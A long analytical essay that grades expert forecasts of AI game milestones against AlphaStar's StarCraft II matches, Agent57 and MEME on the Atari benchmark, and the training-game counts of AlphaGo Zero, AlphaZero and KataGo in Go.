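| 12 December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch, playing Protoss instead of his usual Zerg | All visible units on the whole map, as a list | AlphaStar won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist | The same | AlphaStar won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa, in a live broadcast | A list limited to one screenful at a time | MaNa won 1–0 |
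| Summer 2019 | Anonymous opponents on the European ladder | A list with a camera restriction | Grandmaster league with all three races |
| November 2019 | Joona "Serral" Sotala, at Blizzard's convention BlizzCon | Probably the same as on the ladder | 4–1 to AlphaStar in reports at the time |

DeepMind kept the December results secret until the January broadcast. Even people who followed the subject had expected such a win to take longer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 258 users predicted when a program would win impressively against a professional (*When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*). Their median was August 2019, about six months after the announcement. Such a win was easier to achieve than the survey's milestone, because the program didn't have to play from video or beat the best players.

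DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, describes MaNa as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. A program equal to him would win 5–0 only once in 32 matches, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the conditions favored the program. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one map, and the professionals faced a different agent each time, so they couldn't exploit habits they had noticed in earlier games.

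In January, MaNa found that the agent handled its units badly when he harassed it, so he kept harassing it and won. DeepMind had just introduced the camera restriction, which stopped AlphaStar from seeing the whole map at once. Korzekwa points out that this agent had also trained for only seven days, half as long as those that beat MaNa in December. During training, agents at about that stage lost 94% of their games against the December group. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training explain the defeat, but one game isn't enough to tell whether they did or whether AlphaStar had an exploitable flaw all along.

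The ladder games were a better test because they involved far more opponents and covered all three races. AlphaStar played through anonymous accounts, and the ladder's usual system chose the maps and opponents. Vinyals and colleagues tested a partly trained version over 60 games with each race. The final version started from that version's ratings and played 30 more games with each race. It finished with ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, each above 99.8% of ranked players.

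That percentage is a less impressive measure of how close AlphaStar came to the champions. Scientific American puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of the European region's 90,000 players, so about 135 people in that region alone could have been at or above its level. Grandmaster league takes the top 200. Most of its players are extremely good at StarCraft II, but not all of them are among the best in the world.

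Anonymity also made it harder for opponents to prepare for AlphaStar. The professionals who played Pluribus had 12 days to look for flaws, but a ladder opponent typically met AlphaStar once, without knowing that it was a program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder games don't measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. Some players later identified likely AlphaStar games from the recordings. In these, Korzekwa found errors that skilled people almost never make, such as placing buildings that trapped the program in its own base. From the incomplete records available before DeepMind published its results, he estimated that AlphaStar won most of its games against Grandmaster players but wasn't rated highly enough to be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

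### Are professionals "the best human players"?

If "the best human players" means strong professionals, AlphaStar met that part of the wording in December 2018. TLO was playing a race he didn't specialise in, so the matches against MaNa are the better test. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, places MaNa at what seems to be 13th in the 2018 standings of a major professional circuit. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar had reached a high professional level, but doesn't think the result shows that it was generally stronger than MaNa.

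The alternative is to require wins against the world's leading player. Serral, arguably that player in 2019, played AlphaStar at BlizzCon a few days after DeepMind's paper came out. Reports at the time gave the score as 4–1 to AlphaStar, with both sides playing Zerg. Levermore later described the result as two wins in three, with heavy restrictions on Serral. These accounts may refer to different sets of games, and none has the kind of documentation that DeepMind published for the ladder matches.

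Even the 4–1 score is weak evidence that AlphaStar was the stronger player. If Serral had a 60% chance of winning each game, AlphaStar would still win at least four out of five about 9% of the time, and at least two out of three about 35% of the time. Any restriction on Serral would make the result even weaker evidence about his normal play. However, AlphaStar had its lowest ladder rating with Zerg, so a 4–1 win with that race is some reason to think the program was closer to the champions than its ladder position suggests.

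The survey's wording supports an interpretation between these two. It refers to "players", in the plural, and requires a win rate of at least 50%. A natural test would be a series against the top five or ten players in which the program had to win at least half the games. A program could pass that test and still lose most of its games to the world champion. Beating MaNa would be relevant but not enough, and the Serral games are too few to provide the remaining evidence.

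### Did AlphaStar win through speed?

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. A small army can beat a larger one if its player controls each unit separately, pulling damaged ones back and concentrating fire on the weakest enemies. Simple programs have long been able to do this with dozens of units at once, far beyond human ability, though they couldn't beat a strong player. Critics of the December matches said AlphaStar had won through similar unit control.

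DeepMind argued that AlphaStar beat MaNa and TLO through better decisions rather than speed. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

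Korzekwa examined what the players were doing during their fastest five seconds. In AlphaStar's second game against MaNa, MaNa peaked at a rate of 615 actions per minute and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, with precise commands that helped it destroy MaNa's army.

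He then studied 15 recorded games between professionals. The players often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but in combat their peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. He couldn't confidently identify anyone who exceeded 400 to 450 in combat without padding the count with unnecessary or unrelated commands. In its five December games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times. It won all five games and had a burst of nearly 500 or more in each.

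Korzekwa decided by eye which actions belonged to combat, and he says he isn't an expert player. His software also misplaced some events by a few seconds. The difference he found is probably too large for these problems to explain. He concludes that AlphaStar's speed substantially influenced the match and was probably the reason it won, although he thinks this is harder to establish than many critics assumed.

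On the ladder, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, according to its second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019). Each action could count as up to three on the game's own counter, so in theory the limit allowed almost 800 actions per minute. In practice AlphaStar seems to have been much slower. The likely AlphaStar games that Korzekwa looked at peaked at about 380, and the peak did not come in combat. TLO called the new version "very fair", but he had helped to set the limits and is one of the paper's authors. MaNa also thought the restrictions made for compelling games, though he said he could still spot some of the program's weaknesses.

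None of this would matter to a grader who follows the survey's wording, which has no condition on speed. Irpan (2019), in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, defends winning by speed more generally. In chess and Go, a program can surpass people only by finding better moves. StarCraft also rewards players for executing moves well, so a program that wins with ordinary moves and superb execution is using an option the game provides. He thinks anyone who dislikes this is objecting to the game more than to AlphaStar.

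A grader who adds a speed limit to the StarCraft II milestone is judging a different forecast from the one respondents made. The survey team wrote explicit restrictions into other game milestones when they wanted them. There is still a reasonable case that a speed limit was implied. The survey described StarCraft II to respondents as a game of long-term strategy, with hidden preparations and surprise attacks, and a program that wins every battle through fast clicking can avoid much of that difficulty. Korzekwa also argues that people who want to understand AI progress should care more about a program's decisions than its speed.

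If no speed limit applies, DeepMind made the task harder than necessary, and the ladder results might understate what AlphaStar could have done. A commenter on Levermore's post made this argument, saying he saw no reason why an AlphaStar without speed limits couldn't beat the best humans. But when Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents with looser limits, the agents became weaker. The team tentatively suggests that these agents spent more of their training perfecting small-scale fighting and less on learning varied strategies.

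That experiment was much shorter than the full training, used one map and one race, and tested the agents against other programs. With longer training or human opponents, the extra speed might well have helped. Still, the result means nobody can assume the 2019 program would have beaten Serral if DeepMind had removed the limit.

### How much harder is a video?

The camera restriction does not meet the survey's screen condition. It limits which part of the map a program can observe in detail, but AlphaStar still received that information as a list. Even on the ladder, the list included visible enemy units across the whole map and left out only some of their attributes when they were off camera. A person sees off-camera units as dots on a small map in the corner of the screen. Korzekwa therefore treated the survey's forecast as unresolved in September 2019, regardless of the match results.

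The camera restriction imposed part of the difficulty of playing from video, because the agent had to choose where to look and remember what it had seen elsewhere. An agent playing from video would also have to interpret the images. In one test by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained only by imitation beat the game's "Elite" computer opponent in 96% of games without the restriction and 87% with it. DeepMind had also estimated in January that, after reinforcement learning, a version with the camera restriction was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map.

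The commenter who thought AlphaStar could win without speed limits also saw no particular reason why a lab couldn't train an image classifier to turn the screen into AlphaStar's usual input. This plan is plausible because StarCraft II can produce a picture and the correct list of units at the same moment, so a lab could generate as many labelled examples as it wanted without paying people to label them, as programmers normally must. The survey's wording doesn't forbid this if it allows any kind of training. Korzekwa talked to people who knew more about machine learning than he did and got the impression that playing from the screen was not out of reach.

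Reading the screen well enough to beat champions would still be harder than recognising units in a still picture. In crowded battles, units cover one another and their health bars overlap, so mistakes would be most likely where they would also do the most harm. Some details appear only after the player selects a unit, so the program would have to use actions to get information that AlphaStar received automatically. The image reader also has to keep up with the game, and any delay it adds reduces the advantage of a computer's fast reactions.

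In early 2019, Korzekwa asked 20 friends, colleagues and members of an online group when they expected a program that played from pixels at human speed and was clearly better than the best human players. Their median answer was two years. The group was small and rated its knowledge of AI at about five out of ten, so its answers add little to the main survey. They do show that people who had just watched AlphaStar play didn't think having to play from screen video would delay progress for long.

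By December 2026, no lab was known to have shown a program that could beat the best players from a video of the screen. Some researchers have used StarCraft II for much smaller problems. *Bi-level graph attention paradigm with differential strategy integration*, for example, tests methods for coordinating groups of units in short battles, such as nine against nine. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy, and the battles involve no economy or scouting. A method that wins all of them might be no closer to beating a professional in a full match.

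DeepMind had little to gain from training AlphaStar on screen video, since reading the game from pixels would have slowed training without improving the program's strategy. There is no published report of a large lab that spent a year on the survey's version of the task and failed.

### Why Levermore changed his verdict

When Levermore first graded the survey, he counted StarCraft as achieved. Alexander, who was working on a similar project, objected in a comment that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. He thought a year of concerted work might have closed the gap, but considered this too speculative to count. Levermore agreed, and on 3 March 2023 he updated his post to mark the milestone as false. The table in his post for Rethink Priorities now also lists it as false.

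He explained that "the best human players" could mean professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, but should probably mean the very best. He thought the games against Serral fell short because of the restrictions on the human player. The commenter who had suggested an image classifier replied that either answer was reasonable. He accepted that AlphaStar hadn't beaten the best players from pixels, but thought a lab could probably have done both if it had wanted to.

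On Levermore's strict reading, AlphaStar failed the screen condition in every match, so he could reach his verdict without settling the meaning of "best". The commenter was applying the lenient reading.

### The forecast dates under each reading

| Reading | When a program met it | Compared with the fixed-probabilities median (mid-2021) | Compared with the aggregate date (mid-2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
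| Beat strong professionals, with any input | December 2018 | 2.5 years earlier | 3.5 years earlier |
| Beat the single best player, with any input | November 2019, if the Serral games count | About 1.5 years earlier | About 2.5 years earlier |
| Strict reading of the full wording | Not by December 2026 | At least 5.5 years later | At least 4.5 years later |
| Lenient reading of the full wording | Probably feasible by mid-2022 | Uncertain, but probably within a year or so | Probably on time or early |

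The rows that allow any input help show how fast game-playing AI advanced, but they can't be used to grade the survey's forecast because they drop one of its conditions. On the strict reading, the forecast was too early. The respondents who named years gave a 90% chance by mid-2026. That date has passed too, though the miss is provisional until mid-2027 because of the survey's one-year allowance. The error would be less serious for the respondents who named probabilities, since they gave only a 70% chance by then.

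On the lenient reading, the resolution depends mainly on what a rich lab could have built if it had started in mid-2021 or mid-2022. The lab would have had DeepMind's published method and no need to limit the program's speed. It could also have used much more computing than AlphaStar's 46 chip-years. AlphaStar was still improving when its training ended, having risen from the top 0.5% of players after 27 days to the top 0.15% after 44. A program that reads the screen image looks achievable in a year with unlimited labelled examples.

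Whether a lab could have made the program strong enough seems to be the greater uncertainty. Longer training might have taken it past the remaining human players, but it might also have left the kind of flaw that MaNa exploited, and the best professionals would find such flaws if they played it often. DeepMind had needed about two years from announcing its project to beat any professional, and its October version still made mistakes that a good human wouldn't. A lab that started in mid-2022 would have had until mid-2023, nearly four years after the ladder games, to finish the work. The aggregate date is therefore more likely right than wrong on the lenient reading, though the five-year median is rather less certain.

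## All Atari games: Agent57's benchmark scores and the human baseline

One of the survey's two Atari milestones was to "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". In both forms of the question, the median date by which respondents gave this an even chance was mid-2026, and the aggregate date was early 2025. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Atari programs learn from the screen image, so the video condition that AlphaStar failed is not a problem here. If Agent57 counts, the milestone was met about six years before the median date. It may not count, because the benchmark covers only 57 of the hundreds of Atari games, and the human scores came from a tester who had practised each game for about two hours.

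### The 57 games and the normalised score

Researchers run the games in the Arcade Learning Environment, software from 2013 that emulates the Atari 2600 console. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats the software creators' reasons for using Atari games: they are varied, they are interesting enough to represent problems a program might face in practice, and outside companies made them, so researchers couldn't design them to suit their own methods.

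Raw scores aren't comparable across games. A perfect result in Pong is 21, while good programs score nearly a million in Asterix. Researchers therefore convert each score to a scale on which random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%:

normalised score = (program − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human baseline is 30.5 and Agent57 scored 790.4. Its normalised score is (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 27.4, or about 2,740%. In Skiing, scores are negative because players lose points for time and missed gates. Random play scores −17,098.1, the human baseline is −4,336.9 and Agent57 scored −4,202.6, so its normalised score is 12,895.5 / 12,761.2, or 101%. The best possible Skiing score is −3,272, so no player could get a normalised score above about 108%.

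The survey's milestone requires success on all games, so the number of games with a normalised score above 100% is a better guide than the average score. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had a higher mean normalised score than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%), but it beat the human baseline on only 51 games. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and about zero on Venture.

Even that number can be misleading, because a program can beat the human baseline in Tennis without playing. The baseline is −8.3, meaning that the human usually lost to the computer opponent. A program that never serves scores 0, which is 154% on the normalised scale. MuZero scored exactly 0. Agent57 scored 23.84, so it must have played well.

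### Why a few games held out

The survey named Frostbite as a hard game because it requires planning and the deep Q-network had played it poorly. Agent57 later scored 541,281 on it, against the human baseline of 4,335, and MuZero scored higher still. Agents took longest to master games whose rewards were very rare or came very late.

In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that starts by moving at random has nothing to learn from. Pitfall also deducts points for mistakes, so random play scores −229 and a program can do better by standing still. MuZero scored zero in both games.

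Skiing gives its reward only at the end of the run, with a five-second penalty for each missed gate. To improve, a program has to connect a poor final result with something it did hundreds of steps earlier. MuZero scored −29,968, far worse than random play. It also did worse than random in Solaris, a space game that has delayed rewards too.

Methods that improved play on one kind of game often worsened it on another. Never Give Up, the DeepMind program that Agent57 was built on, explored well and made progress on the games with rare rewards. But it played Surround about as badly as a random player, although an older program had already achieved the best possible score on that game. Never Give Up and MuZero each beat the human baseline on 51 games, but not the same 51 games.

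### How Agent57 learned

Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty reward

The program bases its novelty reward on a memory of the current game, giving itself less for situations that resemble earlier ones. It then multiplies this reward by a number between 1 and 5, which is higher for screens it has rarely seen across all its training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program therefore earns rewards for entering new rooms long before it scores a point.

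The number β controls how much novelty matters. The program wanders instead of scoring if β is too high, but may never find the first reward if β is zero. Agent57 therefore learns 32 strategies, or policies, at once, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3.

The policies also differ in how much they value later rewards. Each has a discount factor γ, and a reward *k* decisions away counts for γᵏ of its value. Agent57 makes 15 decisions per second of game time, so a reward one minute away is 900 decisions away. It counts for about 0.01% of its value if γ is 0.99, and 91% if γ is 0.9999. Skiing needs the higher γ. When Badia and colleagues fixed γ at 0.9999 in an older program, the program came close to the human's Skiing score, but training became unstable across the full set of games.

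In about half of the training games, a controller picks the policy with the best recent scores, with a bonus for policies it has seldom tried. In the other half it picks at random, which can reveal when a neglected policy has become useful. In Skiing, the controller soon settled on a policy that gives weight to distant rewards. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory policies and later switched to ones aimed at scoring points.

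Agent57 also uses separate neural networks to predict game rewards and novelty rewards. Badia and colleagues showed why with a small test in which a program had to find a coin in an empty room, and touching the coin ended the game. The program scores best by going straight to the coin but sees the most new places by avoiding it. A single network had trouble learning both strategies as the novelty reward grew, but two networks could learn them. The Atari game Surround has a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent earns a point but also ends the exploration. With separate networks, the program's score on Surround rose from the level of random play to nearly perfect.

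### How much play it needed

Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play per game. Skiing was the last game on which it passed the baseline, after 78 billion frames, or 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. DeepMind ran 256 copies of the game in parallel, so the training took about two weeks at most.

Agent57 scored above the human baseline on all 57 games, but on some of them its lead was far from secure. Badia and colleagues averaged six training runs for each game and reported the highest average reached during training, which favours lucky peaks. In Skiing, Agent57 beat the human baseline by 134 points, with a reported spread of 608 between runs. In Private Eye, it led by about 10,000 points, with a spread of nearly 30,000. If those spreads are standard deviations, neither lead is statistically significant.

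A later DeepMind program, MEME, removed most of this doubt. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, built it by modifying Agent57 to learn more from each frame. MEME trains all 32 policies on every piece of play, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. MEME also learns from its newest estimates of future reward instead of an older copy. This normally makes training unstable, so MEME ignores updates that would push an estimate further from the older copy's when the two are already too far apart.

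| System | Play per game | Equivalent at normal speed | Games above the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | About 430,000 frames of practice | 2 hours | (sets the baseline) |
| MuZero | 20 billion frames | 10.6 years | 51 |
| Agent57 | 78 billion frames | 41 years | 57 |
| MEME | 200 million frames | 39 days | 54 |
| MEME | 390 million frames | 75 days | 57 |

Kapturowski and colleagues trained MEME for up to a billion frames and repeatedly recalculated its results from random sets of three of its six runs. MEME stayed above the human baseline on all 57 games in at least 95% of these samples. The difference in required play was largest in Skiing, where Agent57 needed 721 times as much as MEME. MEME practised for about 900 times as long as the human, but the milestone sets no limit on practice, unlike the survey's separate twenty-minute Atari milestone.

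Agent57 and MEME both train a new network for each game. A single network that plays every game would be more impressive, and it was harder to achieve. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that Gato, one network trained on many kinds of task, including controlling a robot, beat the human baseline on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari beat it on 44 of 51. That version learned from recordings of other programs, and those programs were also below the baseline on the other seven games. The survey's wording doesn't require a single network, so these results don't count against Agent57.

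### Grace's case for counting Agent57

Grace discussed the milestone on 1 April 2020, right after DeepMind's announcement, and concluded that it was more likely than not to be feasible. Her argument depends on the human comparison, the ban on game-specific knowledge, and the generalization from 57 games to all Atari games.

She traced the human baseline for at least 49 of the 57 games to the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, whose researchers had employed a professional games tester. She was less sure about the other eight but assumed a similar standard. Those eight include Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris, so it is less certain who set the baseline for some of the hardest games.

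Grace's impression was that Agent57 had no game-specific knowledge, though she said she didn't know the technical details well. Those details support her impression. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists ways in which researchers had been giving programs hints about particular games. Some told the program when it had lost a life, and some removed the joystick actions that had no effect in a given game. Agent57 used neither hint, chose from all 18 actions in every game, and had the same settings throughout. Go-Explore, a rival program that also did well across the benchmark, is a weaker candidate because Kapturowski and colleagues say its way of simplifying the screen is highly specific to Atari.

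Researchers chose some settings with the hard games in mind. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME on eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris, then applied the same settings to all 57. It would be a stretch to call this game-specific knowledge, because a general preference for novelty or patience is not a fact about any one game.

A program could also memorise a sequence of moves, because the Atari emulator always responds the same way to the same inputs. Agent57's games began with a random number of idle steps, which is a mild safeguard. A stronger safeguard is to make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the program chose. Kapturowski and colleagues found that MEME's results were similar under that rule, so memorisation probably doesn't explain them.

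### Can 57 games stand for hundreds?

Grace thought most respondents probably took "all Atari games" to mean the benchmark, or at most every Atari 2600 game. She argued that Agent57 was good evidence even on the broader interpretation, because of how researchers had picked the games. The benchmark's creators started with 381 games listed on Wikipedia. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, worked in the emulator, and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed. They then drew 50 at random. They had used another five for development, and Grace didn't know where the last two of the 57 came from.

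If five of the 123 games had been too hard for Agent57, the chance that the random sample of 50 missed all five would be only about 7%. If just one had been too hard, the chance of missing it would be 59%. The sample is therefore strong evidence that Agent57's methods would work on nearly all of the 123 games, but weak evidence that they would work on every one.

This calculation also assumes the method existed before the draw, but researchers spent about eight years improving their programs on these particular games. They worked on exploration partly because their programs kept failing at Montezuma's Revenge. A different 50 games might have included another obstacle that nobody had worked on yet. Grace considered this possibility but doubted that a lab would need more than a year to overcome such an obstacle.

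Her judgment looks even better after MEME. Training on all 381 games on the original list for 390 million frames each would take about 149 billion frames, less than twice what Agent57 needed for Skiing alone. A well-funded lab could do that quickly and spend the rest of the year on any games where the agent fell short. Some of the 381 games have no single-player mode, so "outperform" would need a different meaning for them, but respondents probably didn't have those games in mind.

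### How good was the tester?

The tester played on the same emulator as the programs, without sound, and couldn't pause or save. After about two hours of practice on a game, the tester played around 20 rounds of at most five minutes each, and the average score became the baseline. The baseline doesn't represent expert play. In Badia and colleagues' table, the human lost on average in Tennis, Double Dunk and Fishing Derby, and scored 30.5 in Breakout, where MuZero got 864.

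The time limits may also have favoured the program. Agent57 could play each round for up to 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in easy games such as Atlantis, where a good program never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. If the human scores in the Agent57 comparison all came from five-minute rounds, the program had up to six times as long to collect points.

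The longer time limit probably didn't change the result in many games. Agent57's normalised score is above 600% on 40 of the 57, so it would still lead on those if the extra time had multiplied its advantage over random play by six. Some of the other 17, including Skiing, Bowling and Pong, end by themselves or have a maximum score, but the longer limit could have mattered in slower games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Solaris, where Agent57 scored 197% and 387%.

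Toromanoff and colleagues proposed using human world records as the baseline instead of the tester's scores. They found records for 58 games on Twin Galaxies, a site that registers high scores. On the usual normalised scale, the median record was about 4,400%, more than twice Agent57's median of 1,933%. When they set the records as 100%, their own best program had a median of 3%. That program was older and weaker than Agent57, but *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) collected records for all 57 games and still judged the best programs far from superhuman. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) also proposed counting the games in which a program breaks the human record.

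These comparisons are a good reason not to call Agent57 superhuman at Atari, but they matter much less for the survey. The survey's Atari milestone refers to professional game testers, while its StarCraft II and Angry Birds milestones refer to the best human players. People also set many of the Atari records over several hours of play.

A harder objection is that a professional tester with weeks of practice might beat Agent57 on some games. The milestone doesn't specify how much practice the testers should have. But the survey question cited the 2015 deep Q-network paper, and the survey's twenty-minute Atari question uses "professional game testers" for the human baseline in that paper, so the survey team evidently meant testers with two hours of practice. Respondents who knew the paper would have understood this, but others might have imagined a stronger opponent.

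### The verdict decides the direction of the error

Levermore (2023) marked the milestone as false in early 2023, almost three years after Agent57 and about five months after MEME. His strict reading clearly supports that judgment, since neither program had been shown to beat testers on every Atari game.

Levermore's verdict of "false" improved the respondents' score. The fixed-probabilities median gave the milestone a 10% chance within five years, and Levermore used that figure for his grading date. A 10% forecast has a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. Changing the verdict to "true" would therefore have worsened the average score across all 32 milestones by 0.025.

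| What counts as reaching the milestone | Date | Compared with the ten-year median (mid-2026) | Compared with the aggregate date (early 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57's results on 57 games | March 2020 | 6 years earlier | 5 years earlier |
| MEME's more secure results on the same games | September 2022 | Almost 4 years earlier | 2.5 years earlier |
| A public program that beats testers on every Atari game | Not met by Agent57 or MEME | At least half a year later, if still unmet in December 2026 | At least 1.7 years later, if still unmet in December 2026 |

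The lenient reading is much more convincing here than for StarCraft II, where AlphaStar had never played from video. Agent57 had already done the required task on a largely random sample of the games and only had to repeat it on more of them. Readers who distrust its narrow leads in Skiing and Private Eye can use MEME's date instead, and the forecast is still several years too late.

The respondents who named years were therefore too pessimistic about this milestone. Agent57 appeared more than a year before the date by which they gave the task a 10% chance of being feasible, and with the survey's one-year allowance it may have been feasible as early as 2019. The respondents who named probabilities are harder to fault, because they gave it a 50% chance by mid-2026 and were not asked about any earlier date.

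## Go: training records set against a professional's lifetime of games

Unlike the Atari milestone, the Go milestone limits how much a program can practise. AI had already beaten a champion, so the difficulty lies in that limit. A program has to defeat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". By the survey's figures, Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games, while AlphaGo had trained on a hundred million. The main published training runs since then have used between 4.2 million and 140 million games, or 84 to 2,800 times Lee's total. None of them meets the condition, but the developers had little reason to use fewer games, so a program may not need this many.

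### A forecast about practice

AlphaGo beat Lee, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 before the survey opened, so the aggregate date of 2034 forecasts a different achievement from AI's first win over a top Go player. The 18 years between the 2016 match and that date therefore do not measure the experts' error.

Grace and colleagues' survey paper makes the Go forecast easy to misread. Its main timeline labels the milestone "Go (same training as human)", and the caption describes every milestone on the chart as AI matching or surpassing human experts. A reader who skips the words in brackets will think that researchers expected professional-level Go in the 2030s. The milestone's full wording appears only in a long table at the end of the paper.

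In mid-2016, AlphaGo's standard of play was still open to some doubt, since it had beaten one leading player in one match. Stronger evidence came in January 2017, when a later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017. But this doubt can't explain why the respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years at only 10%, and the only plausible reason is the milestone's limit on training games.

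AI Impacts credits the rough estimate of 50,000 games to a 2015 paper by Lake and colleagues on how people and machines learn. That is between four and five games a day for 30 years. If Lee actually played half or twice as many, the verdict on each program below would be the same.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo learned first by predicting the moves of human experts and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random play and improved by training a neural network on the results of its own searches (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*).

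The network looks at a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A tree search then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The search runs 1,600 simulations for every move. In each one, it follows a line of play until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, asks the network to evaluate that position, and passes the result back up the line. At every step along the way, it chooses the move with the highest value of

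*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high *P* that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as *N* grows.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three sensible moves, and *c* is 1:

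| Move | Network's probability *P* | Visits *N* | Average result *Q* | *Q* plus the exploration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| B | 30% | 15 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| C | 10% | 5 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

The next simulation will try move B, which looks slightly worse than A but has been explored much less. If the search stopped here, its move probabilities would be each move's share of the visits: 80%, 15% and 5%. Visit shares are usually better than the network's initial probabilities, here 60%, 30% and 10%, because the search has looked ahead.

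That improvement is what the program learns from. After each game, AlphaGo Zero adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimate of the winner comes closer to the actual result. For one position, the quantity it tries to reduce is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + a penalty for large network weights

where *z* is the result of the game, *v* is the network's estimate of it, π stands for the search's preferences and *p* for the network's move probabilities. A better network then makes the next searches stronger, and those searches provide better targets for the network.

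AlphaGo Zero generated its games in batches of 25,000, so two batches equal the number of games a professional plays in a lifetime. An untrained network guided play in the first batch.

### The totals

| Training run | Self-play games | Multiples of 50,000 | Simulations per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, by the survey's estimate | 100 million | 2,000 | | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 | 1,600 | Beat the AlphaGo that had played Lee 100–0 |
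| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 580 | 1,600 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 version | 21 million | 420 | 800 | Beat the 3-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 version | 140 million | 2,800 | 800 | Won 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |
| KataGo, 2019 | 4.2 million | 84 | About 225, later 400, on average | Won 239 of 400 games against the superhuman program ELF OpenGo |

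Within a year and a half of the survey, AlphaGo Zero's short run produced a much stronger program using about a twentieth of the games that the survey attributed to AlphaGo. Training game totals did not keep falling after that, but a respondent who expected sample efficiency to keep improving at that speed could reasonably have put the milestone in the early 2020s.

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero rotated and reflected each Go position to make eight training examples from one. AlphaZero didn't, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry, so it got fewer training examples from each Go game.

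AlphaZero's two published training totals for Go are hard to reconcile. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 21 million games over 34 hours. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a computer Go mailing list, Yamashita (2019) pointed out that the 2018 journal version raised the Go figures to 140 million games and 13 days but left those for chess and shogi unchanged. He asked whether this was a typing error. DeepMind's announcement (2018) also gives 13 days, so at least the longer training time seems to be deliberate. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the number of games AlphaZero needed could be off by a factor of almost seven.

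### How many games each level of play took

The total number of games in a training run includes those played after the program passed the best humans, so it overstates how many the milestone requires. The developers also reported some results from partway through training, which allow a fairer comparison. The figures for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in this table are estimates that assume a steady rate of play.

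| Program | Level reached | Games | Multiples of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Grabs stones like a human beginner (3 hours) | About 200,000 | 4 |
| KataGo | Strong or top amateur | 400,000 | 8 |
| KataGo | Strong professional | 1 million | 20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Passes the AlphaGo that beat Lee (36 hours) | About 2.5 million | 49 |
| KataGo | Superhuman | 2.5 million | 50 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 version | Passes the AlphaGo that beat Lee (8 hours) | About 5 million | 99 |
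| AlphaZero, 2018 version | Passes the AlphaGo that beat Lee (30 hours) | About 13.5 million | 269 |

The last figure relies on *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the 2018 journal version of the paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

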